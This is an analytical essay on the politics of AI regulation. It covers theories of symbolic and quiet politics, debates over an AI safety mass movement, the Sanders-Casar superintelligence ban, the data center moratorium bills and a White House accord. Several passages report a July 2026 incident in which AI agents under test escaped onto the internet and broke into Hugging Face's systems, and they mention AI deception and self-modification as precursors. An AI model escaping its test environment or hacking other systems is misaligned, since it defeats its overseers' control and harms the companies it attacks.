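3. A few organized firms, which know exactly which clauses cost them money, carry on the argument with the agency that administers the law.
4. The firms end up with most of the substance, and the public keeps the title.

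He also expected the most publicized provisions to have the least effect on who gets what. This fits Lundgren and Tallberg's finding that people care more about a proposal's stated purpose than its mechanisms.

A practical weakness of the theory is that anyone who dislikes a law can call it symbolic. Econlib's *a must read* (2010) applied Edelman's term "symbolic reassurance" to Elizabeth Warren, whose admirers would presumably disagree. Settling such a dispute requires reading the law's operative text and then watching how the agency applies it.

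I doubt that Edelman's theory supports distrust of popular movements, though people also cite it for that. The losers in his theory are unorganized, whereas a movement with members, a budget and a lawyer who reads the regulations is an organized interest. Such a movement might keep watching after the law passes, which Edelman's public fails to do.

### Salience and complexity

William Gormley sorted regulatory issues in 1986 by two properties, salience and complexity, meaning how much specialist knowledge an issue demands. Gormley gave each combination a name:

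| | Simple issue | Complex issue |
|---|---|---|
| Few people watching | Street-level politics | Board room politics |
| Many people watching | Hearing room politics | Operating room politics |

Each type of politics has its own participants, criteria and typical failures. Frontier AI rules began in "board room" politics, which handles complex issues that get little public attention. More attention can move them into "operating room" politics, where issues are prominent as well as complex, but it doesn't make the rules less complex.

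The public can, however, take up a simpler issue. A data center moratorium is highly salient and almost anyone can understand it, so it belongs in the hearing room. Citizens have good reason to prefer that setting. Gormley (1983) hypothesized in *Policy, Politics, and Public Utility Regulation* that grass-roots groups would be effective on issues of low technical complexity. A group that wants to win something may therefore choose the moratorium even if every member understands model evaluations, so misdirected demands need not come from ignorance.

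Gormley also studied "proxy advocates", state officials such as an attorney general or a consumer counsel who argue on the public's behalf. He recalled in *Alternative Perspectives on Intergovernmental Relations* that citizen groups and proxy advocates had been very active in three quarters of the states, and effective in some areas but not others. He thought this was probably as it should be, because regulators can take up the responsible suggestions and deflect the rest, whereas orders from judges and legislators leave them less discretion. But this works only where there is a regulator, and Congress has not created one for frontier AI.

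### Leicht's case against building a movement

In September 2025, some AI safety advocates had few victories in Washington and wanted to create a popular movement. Leicht argued that deliberately building and steering one would probably do more harm than good, though he considered public concern about AI one of the field's main assets.

He argues that few people will march over the technical details of losing control of an AI system, so a movement has to recruit people who worry about jobs, the environment, inequality or big technology companies, with a message broad enough for all of them. In his account, these members commit to vague ideas and a few specific demands, and they judge the movement by whether it wins those demands. Changing a demand can then feel like betrayal, and disputes over the change can split the movement.

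Fixed demands suit AI policy poorly because the useful rules keep changing. Leicht lists several reasons, including the competitiveness of Chinese models, the split between training and inference compute, and the growing role of post-training. If a movement had organized around a pause at GPT-4-level capabilities, or around a training threshold of about 10^25 operations, he wrote, its demand would have been unworkable by 2025.

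The GPT-4 example is realistic. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Companies have since released many stronger models, so a movement that still kept that limit would oppose products that many of its own supporters use.

The 10^25 example is weaker evidence against movements because specialists chose that number for the EU's AI Act, and officials have also been slow to revise it.

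Popular demands for a pause often contain no number. "Until proven safe" can't go out of date as 10^25 did, but it lets legislators decide what satisfies it. This leads to another of Leicht's objections. A politician who answers a movement's demand hopes for votes in return. If the movement wants one particular rule, the politician has to deliver that rule to earn them, but if it wants "AI regulation", many bills will do, including ineffective ones. A movement thus has to choose between a precise demand that may go out of date and a vague one that weak bills can satisfy. Leicht makes both points but doesn't say which problem is worse.

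He also argues that nobody can observe a fall in extinction risk. Road safety campaigners, by contrast, can count deaths, so they can move from seat belts to car design to speed limits and justify each change by the same measure. Some apparent victories could backfire, for instance if companies stop releasing their most advanced models but keep using them internally.

This seems right about extinction itself, but less so about the events that might precede it. The public learned about the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, and a law requiring developers to report escapes and near misses could provide a running count. Broadening California's and Illinois's narrow definitions of an incident would therefore help with Leicht's problem as well as with enforcement.

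Finally, Leicht expects related grievances to take over the movement. Hostility to corporations, worries about bias and concern for the environment all have simpler remedies and more supporters than AI safety does. When leaders struggle to say what members should do next, he expects members to take up the demands of those causes, and he expects a populist 2028 election cycle to encourage this. Schattschneider described a similar process in which one conflict displaces another, but here the competing cause is already inside the movement.

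Leicht also worries about credibility. In 2025, 99 senators voted down a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. He thinks popular opposition, voiced by figures such as Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn, persuaded them because it looked genuine. If safety funders had organized it, supporters of the moratorium could have dismissed it as astroturf. He would prefer narrow organizations that each speak for a particular group.

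*Should AI safety be a mass movement?*, a forum post that also leans toward persuading officials and experts, argues that if voters split over AI safety along party lines, policy will follow the pro-safety party's ideology, and legitimate concerns that don't fit it will get less attention. The post notes that bureaucrats handle some risks well without popular demand, such as biological weapons and asteroid impacts. Unlike asteroid impacts, however, AI makes money for several of the world's most valuable companies.

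### Why attention might help

Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) is the main scholarly argument for a more public fight. Culpepper studied corporate takeover rules in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan, and found that managers usually got the rules they wanted. He attributed this to low salience. When voters don't care about an issue, politicians leave it to people who understand it, many of whom work for the companies concerned. Expertise and lobbying have less influence once voters pay attention, because a politician can then gain by opposing business. Managers had a harder time over executive pay, which made headlines.

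Frontier AI before 2026 looks like a good example of quiet politics, because the subject is technical and companies keep much of the relevant information to themselves. If Culpepper is right, advocates who keep the discussion among experts are choosing the setting in which industry is strongest. But his finding is about who wins. A rule can hurt business and still be blunt, so a defeat for the AI companies would not necessarily produce technically precise rules.

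Arthur Lupia's 1994 article, *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias*, deals with the worry that voters don't understand the details. In November 1988, Californians voted on five competing and complicated ballot measures on insurance reform. Lupia surveyed 339 voters in Los Angeles County as they left the polls. Those who knew little about the measures but knew what the insurance industry wanted voted much like the best-informed voters. People who knew neither voted differently.

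By analogy, a voter could judge an AI bill without knowing what 10^26 operations means if she knows who supports the bill and what they want. But the insurance industry had a position that voters could identify, whereas AI companies disagree about regulation and much of the public doesn't distinguish between them. A voter who distrusts every AI company learns little when one endorses a bill and another opposes it. The analogy is also limited because Lupia's voters were choosing between finished texts. Endorsements can help people pick the better of two bills, but somebody still has to write a good bill and put it before voters.

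Legislators can also use public support to pass a broad legal duty in answer to a demand to "make AI safe", then have specialists at an agency set the thresholds, choose the tests and revise both as the technology changes. This is perhaps the best reason to doubt that a simple demand must produce a simple law.

Lavertu's *Public Attention and Statutory Delegation of Executive-Branch Policymaking Discretion* gives some reason to doubt that Congress would leave the details to agencies. The study covers laws enacted from 1947 through 1992 and measures public attention with Gallup's question about the country's "most important problem". Congress delegated less discretion on the issues that the public was most likely to name, and tended to choose designs that insulated the agencies in those areas. Public attention was a far more robust predictor of delegation than divided government. So legislators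 may keep control of the details on the subjects where popular pressure is greatest.

Attention over the long term mattered in that study, and once Lavertu accounted for it, salience at the time of enactment predicted little or nothing. AI was hardly a voting issue before 2026, so Congress might still be willing to delegate, at least for a while. But delegation would move the argument over details to an agency, where most voters wouldn't see it and where Edelman and Culpepper would both expect industry to do well.

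### Replies from AI advocates

Most of Leicht's critics accept that a popular movement would be messy but argue that the alternative is worse. In *The AI safety movement needs normies*, a spring 2026 essay in Transformer, which covers AI policy, Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First says that Congress will address AI one way or another and that the organized groups that show up will shape the result, so the law will leave out the concerns of safety advocates who stay out of politics.

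Transformer also cites polling against Leicht's fear that a broad coalition will push extinction risk off the agenda. The public already ranks that risk last among its worries about AI, so it may need a coalition to get onto the agenda at all. A San Francisco protest against the AI race in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, while Leading the Future, a network of political committees backed by AI investors and executives, had reported raising more than $75 million. John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, is mainly worried about extinction but thinks advocates must "take side roads to get to the destination".

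The specialists' draft may no longer be an option, which would leave a choice between a popular AI law that safety advocates helped to shape and one that they didn't. But the reply doesn't show that people who join over other AI issues will go on to support frontier safety. A parent who joined because of chatbots may leave once a chatbot law passes. McCoy says that jobs, surveillance and data centers are symptoms of one disease, a group of unaccountable billionaires with too much power. That diagnosis may hold a coalition together, but it doesn't help a drafter decide which models to test.

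Leicht told Transformer that there is a "huge epistemic gap" between insiders and everyone else, and that he has no solution to it. This is a concession, because his preferred approach depends on the insiders.

Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, is more optimistic. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, she says that technical people underestimate the public's ability to understand complex topics, and the University of Maryland's surveys partly support her. She attributes the climate movement's coherence to agreement on one goal, slowing and reversing warming. AI has no agreed equivalent. Striking screenwriters, neighbors of a data center and researchers who write about superintelligence don't want the same thing, and she only wonders whether regular meetings might produce a common aim. PauseAI US instead welcomes people with any concern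 about AI as long as they accept its proposed solutions, according to its organizing director, Felix de Simone. That should keep other interests from taking over the group's demand, but also reduce recruitment.

Rogers also thinks a radical group can help moderates. Insulate Britain blocked major roads to demand home insulation, and the public disliked it. The group said it had failed. Researchers at Social Change Lab nevertheless credit the protests with raising the issue's profile, after which more moderate groups won policy changes. On AI, protesters could likewise draw attention to the issue while others draft careful proposals. Leicht accepts that much research finds this effect, but only where the public can tell the moderates from the radicals. He doubts the public could tell them apart in AI safety, where the same funders may support both.

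Safety advocates may no longer get to decide whether the political fight over AI widens. In *AI populism's warning shots*, Jasmine Sun (2026), a journalist who covers AI, describes an AI populism that nobody in the field had planned. She defines it as a worldview that treats AI as both a technology and an elite political project to resist. She writes that every established interest group, from labor unions to social conservatives, was hurrying to produce an AI plan, and that many attached AI to policies they already wanted. For Senator Bernie Sanders, she writes, AI is a new reason for single-payer healthcare or a tax on billionaires.

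Sun also explains why people support measures that specialists consider useless. Her friends in AI complain that data center moratoriums only move construction elsewhere, and she thinks they are probably right. But most people have no influence over AI companies, so they use whatever leverage they can find. She also says that caring a lot about AI no longer correlates with knowing a lot about it, but this is less convincing because the two were still correlated in Quinnipiac's March poll.

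*Artificial Debates*, a 2026 essay on populism and AI, expects a harsher version of this, in which a political force professionally organizes anti-AI feeling around the demand to "ban it". In its account, a radical position is easier to communicate than a moderate one, so a promise to stop AI taking jobs beats a well-designed retraining program. The polls only partly support this, since respondents prefer a ban to no regulation, but mandatory standards to a ban. A politician who wants to run on a ban therefore does best when nobody else is offering standards. This is close to Schattschneider's view that the power to define the alternatives is the most important one.

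### What each theory predicts

These arguments are compatible in places, but they lead to different expectations about what legislators will enact.

| Argument | What should happen if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Schattschneider: new participants change the subject | Bills and ballot measures shift toward data centers, jobs and children, and frontier testing loses attention without anyone defeating it | Frontier rules advance alongside the popular causes |
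| Edelman: symbols satisfy the public | Well-publicized laws with weak duties, then falling interest and little enforcement | Attention lasts after passage, and agencies impose real penalties |
| Gormley: influence depends on salience and complexity | Citizen groups win on siting and simple prohibitions, but need officials or experts to win on testing | Citizen groups win detailed testing rules on their own |
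| Leicht: movements get stuck or captured | Campaigners repeat demands that specialists have dropped, and their platforms fill up with other causes | A movement revises its main demand and keeps its members |
| Culpepper: business wins quiet fights | Legislators cut audits and fines when few people are watching, and the strictest duties pass when many are | Quiet laws turn out as strict as noisy ones |
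| Lupia: endorsements replace knowledge | Voters who know who backs a measure choose as informed voters do, even on technical texts | Knowing the backers makes no difference to how people vote |
| Delegation: experts fill in the detail | Short statutes with broad duties, and agencies that set and update the numbers | Legislators write the numbers themselves or leave them out |

The most informative cases will be strict, detailed laws that pass while the public is paying attention. Culpepper would expect some, and Edelman would expect them to look better when signed than a few years later. Both could be right if public attention lasts until a law passes but fades before it is enforced. Illinois will be a good test because its audit requirement takes effect only in 2028.

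## What became of the demands for bans, pauses and data center moratoriums?

In July 2026, more than 1,000 OpenAI agents under test found a way onto the internet and exchanged tens of thousands of messages. Some broke into Hugging Face's systems. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office cites the episode as a reason for a ban in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, and adds that Anthropic and Meta have also acknowledged AI systems that hacked into other companies.

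Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3 and introduced it on September 23. Sanders had introduced the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act in March. Congress has passed neither bill, but both specify more of the five parts of a precise rule than a slogan does.

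| Part of the rule | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | AI Data Center Moratorium Act |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it covers | Any person or entity | Anyone who builds or upgrades an AI data center |
| Trigger | For the ban, a system that surpasses people in most domains or could destroy or disempower humanity; for the pause, training on 10^25 or more operations | A site that runs AI models "at scale", or a site above 20 megawatts with high-power racks or liquid cooling |
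| Duty | Never build superintelligence; stop advanced development until a new department has rules; after that, obtain a charter and approval before release | Stop building and upgrading until Congress passes certain laws |
| Checking | Regulators' access to systems, staff and facilities | Quarterly public reports, subpoenas and inspections |
| Penalty | Up to 20 years in prison, loss of the charter, destruction of the technology | None, though officials may tie future permits to compliance |

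### The definition of superintelligence

The newer bill would permanently ban building or deploying artificial superintelligence. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill defines superintelligence as a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

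The sponsors, Sanders and Casar, began with a broader definition. Their September 3 summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" people across "a broad range of domains or tasks". Their September 23 release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted, covers an AI that "exceeds" people "across most domains".

Dropping "match" means the bill would allow AI that only equals people. The September 3 wording would have banned both artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that equals human reasoning, and superintelligence, which surpasses it. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that OpenAI released its Astra model on September 3, and that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. Anyone who took Brockman at his word could have concluded that the bill,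 as then worded, outlawed a product that had just gone on sale.

The change from "a broad range" to "most" also matters because chatbots already match an ordinary person at many tasks, such as translating a letter or writing a short program. It is much harder to argue that they exceed people in most domains.

There is no public evidence that critics caused the change, and the sponsors gave no reason for it. The best-documented criticism from a safety group, the Alliance for Secure AI, came on September 23, when the bill was introduced, which was too late to affect the wording. I suspect a lawyer or adviser privately pointed out the problem with "match", since a careful drafter would probably notice it.

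The September 23 release also omits the first summary's reference to systems that "can easily be modified" to reach the banned level. The omission may mean little, since a statute can keep words that a press release leaves out. But the phrase is important because fine-tuning a finished model can add capabilities cheaply.

Neither wording specifies whose performance counts, and an average adult, a trained professional and the world's best specialist would set very different limits. Neither provides a test, a list of domains or a way to count them. The bill carries prison terms, and a defendant would surely argue that it doesn't give people fair notice of what it forbids. American courts can refuse to enforce a criminal law on that ground.

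### Can a ban defined by its outcome work?

About a year before the bill, Katalina Hernández, a corporate lawyer who has worked for multinational technology companies, criticized proposals to ban any AI that could lead to human extinction. She posted her argument, *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* (2025), on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write.

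Her main objection is that if a law defines what it forbids only by the final result, nobody can show that a company broke the law until that result has happened. In the case of extinction, nobody would be left to enforce the ban. A useful rule has to apply to something earlier that a regulator can observe.

She then answers the objection that courts apply vague definitions all the time. Society can survive a court's mistake about whether a killing was murder or manslaughter, she writes, and the threat of prison discourages people from testing the boundary. She expected an AGI ban to be enforced like the EU's AI Act, with fines after the fact. Companies would treat the fines as a cost of business and work up to the edge of the rule, as multinationals do with tax law. A ban that companies avoid by 80% would be a failure.

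Hernández wants lawmakers to ban measurable precursors, such as an AI's ability to copy itself without help, to acquire resources at scale, and to deceive systematically. She compares these with the numbers in nuclear arms control, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and missiles that carry 500 kilograms over 300 kilometers. If the AI safety field doesn't define the precursors, she warns, policymakers will fall back on compute thresholds.

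The nuclear comparison is looser than she suggests. International inspectors use the plutonium and uranium figures to decide how much missing material they need to be able to detect, and the missile figure comes from a voluntary export arrangement. Officials mostly use those numbers to decide when to look more closely, and defenders of compute thresholds want the same modest role for theirs.

One reader doubted that Hernández's post described real proposals, since most of those he had heard limited training compute or hardware. He cited a proposal to forbid owning more than eight top-of-the-line AI chips. Hernández conceded that her claim was probably too broad and said she had meant the way campaigners talk. She agreed that a hard limit on chips, though imperfect, is workable in a way that "ban extinction-risk AI" isn't.

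Another reader said that a slogan doesn't need to include the details of a law. Campaigners for the 1994 federal assault weapons ban used a few words, while the law listed particular guns and magazine sizes. Hernández replied that campaigners still need an answer when a legislator asks for specifics. A third commenter said that an exact definition can still cover the wrong things, pointing out that many of the gun features named in that law were cosmetic and that powerful hunting rifles remained legal.

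The most serious reply was that waiting for an accurate definition gives companies time to get closer to dangerous capabilities and build up their lobby. Nobody knows where those capabilities begin, so one commenter would start with a rule that is too broad, then narrow it as knowledge improves. Hernández agreed that nobody should wait for a perfect definition.

Her criticism partly applies to the Sanders and Casar bill. The clause on destroying humanity is close to the kind she objected to, but it refers to what a system could do rather than what it has done, so officials could in principle act in time. They would still need evidence that a system could overthrow a government, and no accepted test for that exists. The sponsors chose prison where she had expected only fines. They also included a list of precursors, which she wanted, and a compute threshold, which she feared. Officials would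 probably rely on the list and the threshold long before anyone tried to prove that a system was superintelligent.

### Which models the pause would stop

The pause would start as soon as the bill became law and would cover "advanced AI systems". Stan reports that the sponsors' section-by-section summary defines these as systems trained on 10^25 or more operations. Epoch AI's estimates of training compute show roughly which systems would meet that threshold. For comparison, the table also uses the 10^26 threshold from U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), an earlier Senate bill that would let a cabinet secretary propose a new definition by rule.

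| Model | Epoch AI's estimate of training operations | At or above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2×10^25 | Yes | No |
| Claude Opus 4 (2025) | 5×10^25 to 2×10^26 | Yes | Unclear |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5×10^26 | Yes | Yes |

This threshold would almost certainly cover OpenAI's Astra and the other flagship models of 2026, since GPT-4 passed it three years earlier. In this respect it is better than California's higher threshold, because an outsider can be confident that every leading model exceeds it. The uncertain cases are instead the 22 models near the threshold that Epoch could not rule out. Many of these are probably far from the frontier, but their developers might still have to stop work.

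The pause would not cover small models distilled from large ones, or gains from longer inference unless the department treated those gains as development. Specialized biology models usually need much less training compute than general chatbots, so most would probably fall below the threshold, even though Sanders's office cites the use of AI to create new viruses as a reason for the bill.

People could keep using the models they have. "No one is coming to take away your ChatGPT," Casar said, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). But a pause on development could stop developers from retraining a model to fix a newly discovered safety fault. The law would need an exception for repairs and a way to tell them from upgrades.

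In Europe, the same 10^25 FLOP threshold only triggers extra testing and paperwork. Under the pause, the developer of a mediocre model just above the threshold would have to stop work, while work on a stronger distilled model below it could continue.

### The new department

The bill would leave most of the precision to be worked out later by a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence with a board of scientific advisers. The department would write the rules, monitor frontier systems throughout their life, and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that companies would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment. Scripps News adds that companies would need a federal charter and have to give regulators full access to systems, staff and facilities.

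The bill would leave the details to specialists. The published summaries don't include the standard a model must meet to be approved. California's law has no passing score either, but it only requires a company to publish its results. This department could refuse permission, so a great deal would depend on who ran it.

The pause would end once the department was fully staffed and had clear rules. That condition is more definite than "until proven safe", but it depends on the department's readiness rather than the safety of any model. An administration that disliked the pause could fill the posts quickly, write minimal rules and end it within months. A Congress that refused to fund the posts could extend it for years without voting on AI. The sponsors could reduce both risks by listing what the rules must contain.

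The bill also covers what it calls "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's examples are helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying one's own functions. Casar described the provision as a ban on systems that display these characteristics, but according to Stan, the summary lists self-modification as a warning sign to watch for, which is a very different rule. Current models can clearly deceive people in some settings, so a strict ban on the capacity to deceive would remove the products that Casar promised to leave alone. If the characteristics are warning signs, the department would decide how much deception is too much, and the wording is reasonable.

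Casar also said that the bill bans "AI building AI". Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* describes the target as models that build more advanced versions of themselves without human input. Engineers already use AI models to write code for new AI models. A company could have a person approve each step, however briefly, and argue that the work had human input.

Requiring approval before public deployment wouldn't have prevented the July breach, because OpenAI's agents were in an internal test. Monitoring at every stage, inspectors with access to the company's systems and a charter that officials can revoke might have helped. These provisions cover what happens inside the company, which California's and New York's laws do only through reports. They receive far less attention than the ban, although they probably matter more for frontier risk.

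A person who breaks the ban or the pause could spend up to 20 years in prison, a term Sanders said he modeled on the laws against unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". Scripps News reports that a company could lose its charter and have to hand over its technology for the government to destroy. By comparison, California's maximum fine is $1 million. Prosecutors and juries may hesitate to use penalties this severe when a case depends on an uncertain reading of "most domains".

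### Who supports the ban

Some technical specialists support the bill, so opinion doesn't split neatly between them and the public. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, quotes two supporters from the industry. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a researcher on OpenAI's Safety Systems team, thinks superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong". Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself, thinks existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome on the current path. Both signed in support, though they presumably know how crude a compute threshold is.

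Brendan Steinhauser, chief executive of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, told Roll Call that the sponsors "deserve credit for taking superintelligence seriously" but that a "more measured approach" was necessary. He has asked for a verifiable deal between the United States and China. Casar said that others, some in the industry, object to a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. The bill would make such agreements US policy, and Sanders compares negotiating them to Ronald Reagan's arms talks with Mikhail Gorbachev. But the domestic pause would begin whether or not China agreed to anything, and people who think it is dangerous to slow only the United States will see that as the bill's main defect.

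The bill had little chance in a Republican Congress. Its sponsors said it should be a top priority if Democrats won the midterms, and Democrats did win. The bill expires with the old Congress in January 2027, so someone will have to introduce it again. President Trump could veto it, and he told the United Nations on September 22 that "we will only encourage superintelligence". The next version will probably be more interesting, because members who may have to vote for it will care what the definitions mean.

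Members of Congress also introduced narrower bills that summer. After OpenAI disclosed its July breach, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful models. The FRONTIER Act, which also has sponsors from both parties, would require independent audits. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to speed up pending AI oversight bills, citing agents that had escaped controlled environments. The breach therefore helped the technical bills as well as the sweeping one, which Schattschneider's theory of displacement would not predict.

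### The federal data center bill

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) opens with findings about the dangers of AI, but its operative text is about data center buildings. The findings quote Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 percent, and list the personal fortunes of several technology billionaires.

The bill covers connected sites under common ownership that meet either of two tests. The first is that the site is used to develop or run AI models "at scale", which the bill does not quantify. The second is that the site has a capacity above 20 megawatts and either delivers at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or cools its hardware with liquid.

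People often describe the bill as a moratorium on data centers above 20 megawatts, but a much smaller site could qualify under the "at scale" test. A large liquid-cooled computer that models the weather and runs no AI would meet the 20-megawatt test. Liquid cooling and dense racks are sensible clues that a site is doing AI work, but under the bill they are enough on their own. The largest AI sites use hundreds of megawatts, so a 20-megawatt threshold doesn't single out frontier companies either.

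From the day the bill became law, nobody could start or continue building or upgrading such a site. The ban on upgrading may matter more than the ban on construction, because a developer that couldn't put newer chips into its existing buildings would be stuck with its current computing capacity. But the bill doesn't define an upgrade, and a company would argue that replacing a broken processor with a newer one is maintenance.

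The moratorium would last until Congress passed laws that do all of the following:

- Have the federal government review and approve AI products before release, to ensure that they are safe and effective and do not threaten workers, civil rights or humanity's future.
- Prevent job displacement and share the wealth that AI companies generate.
- Keep new data centers from raising electricity bills or harming the environment, let affected communities reject them, deny them subsidies, and make them create union jobs.

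One of those laws would also have to end the moratorium expressly. Congress could still end it at any time with an ordinary repeal that met none of these conditions, because no Congress can bind a later one. The list serves as a statement of what the sponsors want in exchange for ending the moratorium.

The safety condition is also imprecise. It applies to "artificial intelligence products" without defining them or setting a threshold, so a spam filter would need the same federal approval as a frontier model. The phrase "safe and effective" comes from drug regulation, where agencies have spent decades working out what it requires, but nobody has done this for general-purpose models.

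The drafters focused the checking provisions on the effects of data centers rather than on the models trained there. The Secretary of Energy would publish a quarterly report on each AI data center, covering water, energy, greenhouse gases, wastewater, cooling chemicals, noise, wages and jobs, among other things. Nothing in the list concerns which models a site trains, how much computation it uses for them, or whether anyone has tested them. The Secretary could issue subpoenas and conduct inspections, but only for the purposes of the moratorium and these reports, so an inspector would have no duty to ask about a dangerous model being trained at the site.

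The bill has no fines or prison terms. A court could presumably order a company to stop building, and the Secretary could make future permits depend on compliance. But a moratorium blocking hundreds of billions of dollars in planned spending would need stronger enforcement.

### What stopping construction does to frontier risk

A national halt to data center construction would slow the growth of computing power, one of the main reasons models improve, but it would not affect existing models. Companies could shift the capacity they already have from serving customers to training, and they could keep improving models through better methods and heavier post-training. Firms with large sites already running would gain an advantage over rivals that had planned to build theirs next year, which might slow the race or only reduce the number of companies in it.

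The bill's last section, which few people mention, addresses the usual objection that construction would move abroad. It would prohibit exports of chips, computers, networking equipment and storage for AI data centers, or for training or running AI models at scale, to any country without comparable laws. Those laws would have to cover AI approval, job protection and shared wealth, so hardly any country would qualify. The United States would have to deny AI chips to Britain and Japan as well as to China. This section might slow frontier AI worldwide more than any other part of the bill, and it would probably also cause the most resistance.

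The data center bill is mostly misdirected as a response to frontier risk. Its one relevant tool, a very blunt one, could delay dangerous models, but the bill provides no way to identify which models are dangerous. When the delay ended, nobody would know more about them than before unless Congress had separately passed a good safety law.

The sponsors expect that law to follow. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Introduces Bill to Pause AI Data Center Construction* describes the moratorium as a halt until Congress passes AI legislation that "ensures the safety and prosperity of the American people". Technology companies badly want data centers, but Congress has given them little reason to accept federal review of their models. If construction stops, they need a deal to resume it, and the first term in the bill is pre-release review. There's some evidence that voters would accept this trade. In the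 AI Policy Institute's June survey, support for banning local data centers fell when the alternative included AI safeguards.

Using a federal moratorium as leverage for a safety law would make sense only if the moratorium were much easier to pass than the law, and Congress has shown no sign of that. A moratorium needs a majority in both chambers and either the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto, and a coalition with those votes could pass the safety law directly.

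Local halts work better as leverage because communities can impose them without Congress. If enough counties refuse permits, companies lose money and time, and they have a reason to ask Washington for a settlement. But in a negotiation, they would first offer to pay for their own power supply, recycle their water, hire union labor and build farther from houses. Each of these concessions satisfies some opponents, and most are probably cheaper than letting a federal agency block a model. Opponents who joined over electricity bills would then have what they wanted and little reason to hold out for model testing.

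Sanders's record is more encouraging. His March bill concerned data centers. In June he introduced a bill for a public wealth fund, paid for by a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, and by September he was proposing to regulate AI models. Leicht predicted that campaigns would get stuck on outdated demands or that simpler causes would displace AI safety, but the politician most closely identified with the data center fight moved toward frontier risk within six months. Other opponents of data centers may not follow him.

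### State and local halts

State and local halts are even narrower. New York's moratorium lasts one year, and the Texas pause applies only within the state. Most of the local measures on the November ballots passed, and a poll cited in the Los Angeles Times' report on the Sanders bill helps explain why. It found that 53% of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's effects on the environment, up from 41% a year earlier.

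A local moratorium can be a very precise rule. The county knows who has applied and what they want to build. The company must not build it, any neighbor can see whether it has complied, and the county enforces the rule by withholding a permit. Nobody needs to estimate the size of a training run. A good zoning ordinance is better drafted than the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, measured by the five parts.

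A local moratorium on data centers has almost no effect on frontier risk. A company that loses one site can apply in the next county and train the same model there with the same lack of testing. Many refusals at once would raise costs and cause delays, mostly for companies that had not already secured land and power. Residents who voted against a data center because of noise or electricity prices got a rule that fits their complaint, so the measures are misdirected only for people who hoped they would make AI safer.

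Passage rates are a poor guide to the progress of AI safety. More passed measures would show that opponents of data centers are winning, but would not help settle the question of dangerous models.

### The White House accord

On September 29, six days after Sanders and Casar introduced their ban, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in response to the same pressure. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and that Trump said he would name someone to oversee it.

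The accord covers only the six companies that signed it, so any other developer can ignore it. Its duties sound substantial and include an outside auditor. Illinois will also require one, but its law specifies what the auditor may see and what the company must publish, and it carries fines. NDTV Profit's *‘Robust Internal Control’* (2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding". The accord has no legal force, so a signatory that dismissed its auditor would break its promise without breaking any law.

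That makes it a good example of a hollow rule, as Edelman would have expected. It might still help, because companies that hire auditors now will learn how to work with them, and a later law could make the audits compulsory. Voters told the AI Policy Institute that they preferred mandatory government review to voluntary review.

The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), issued the same day Trump signed an executive order, uses "super intelligence" in its title to mean AI in general. Trump had told the United Nations that all government documents would do this from then on. He objected that the word "artificial" makes intelligence "sound fake". The term had a fairly specific meaning among researchers, and a bill before Congress used it to define a crime. This loss of precision came from the president rather than from popular campaigners, who usually get the blame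 for imprecise language. A voter who now hears one politician promise to encourage superintelligence and another promise to ban it may not realize that they are talking about different things.

The administration has also set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. N1's *Trump formirao posebne "Snage za superinteligenciju"*, a Croatian report relaying POLITICO's account of the group's charter, says the group will run for 120 days unless the White House chief of staff extends it. The group is to report on cybersecurity, standards for advanced models, threats to civil liberties and the consequences of excessive regulation. It has no listed power to stop or inspect a model, though its recommendations could lead to rules that allow this.

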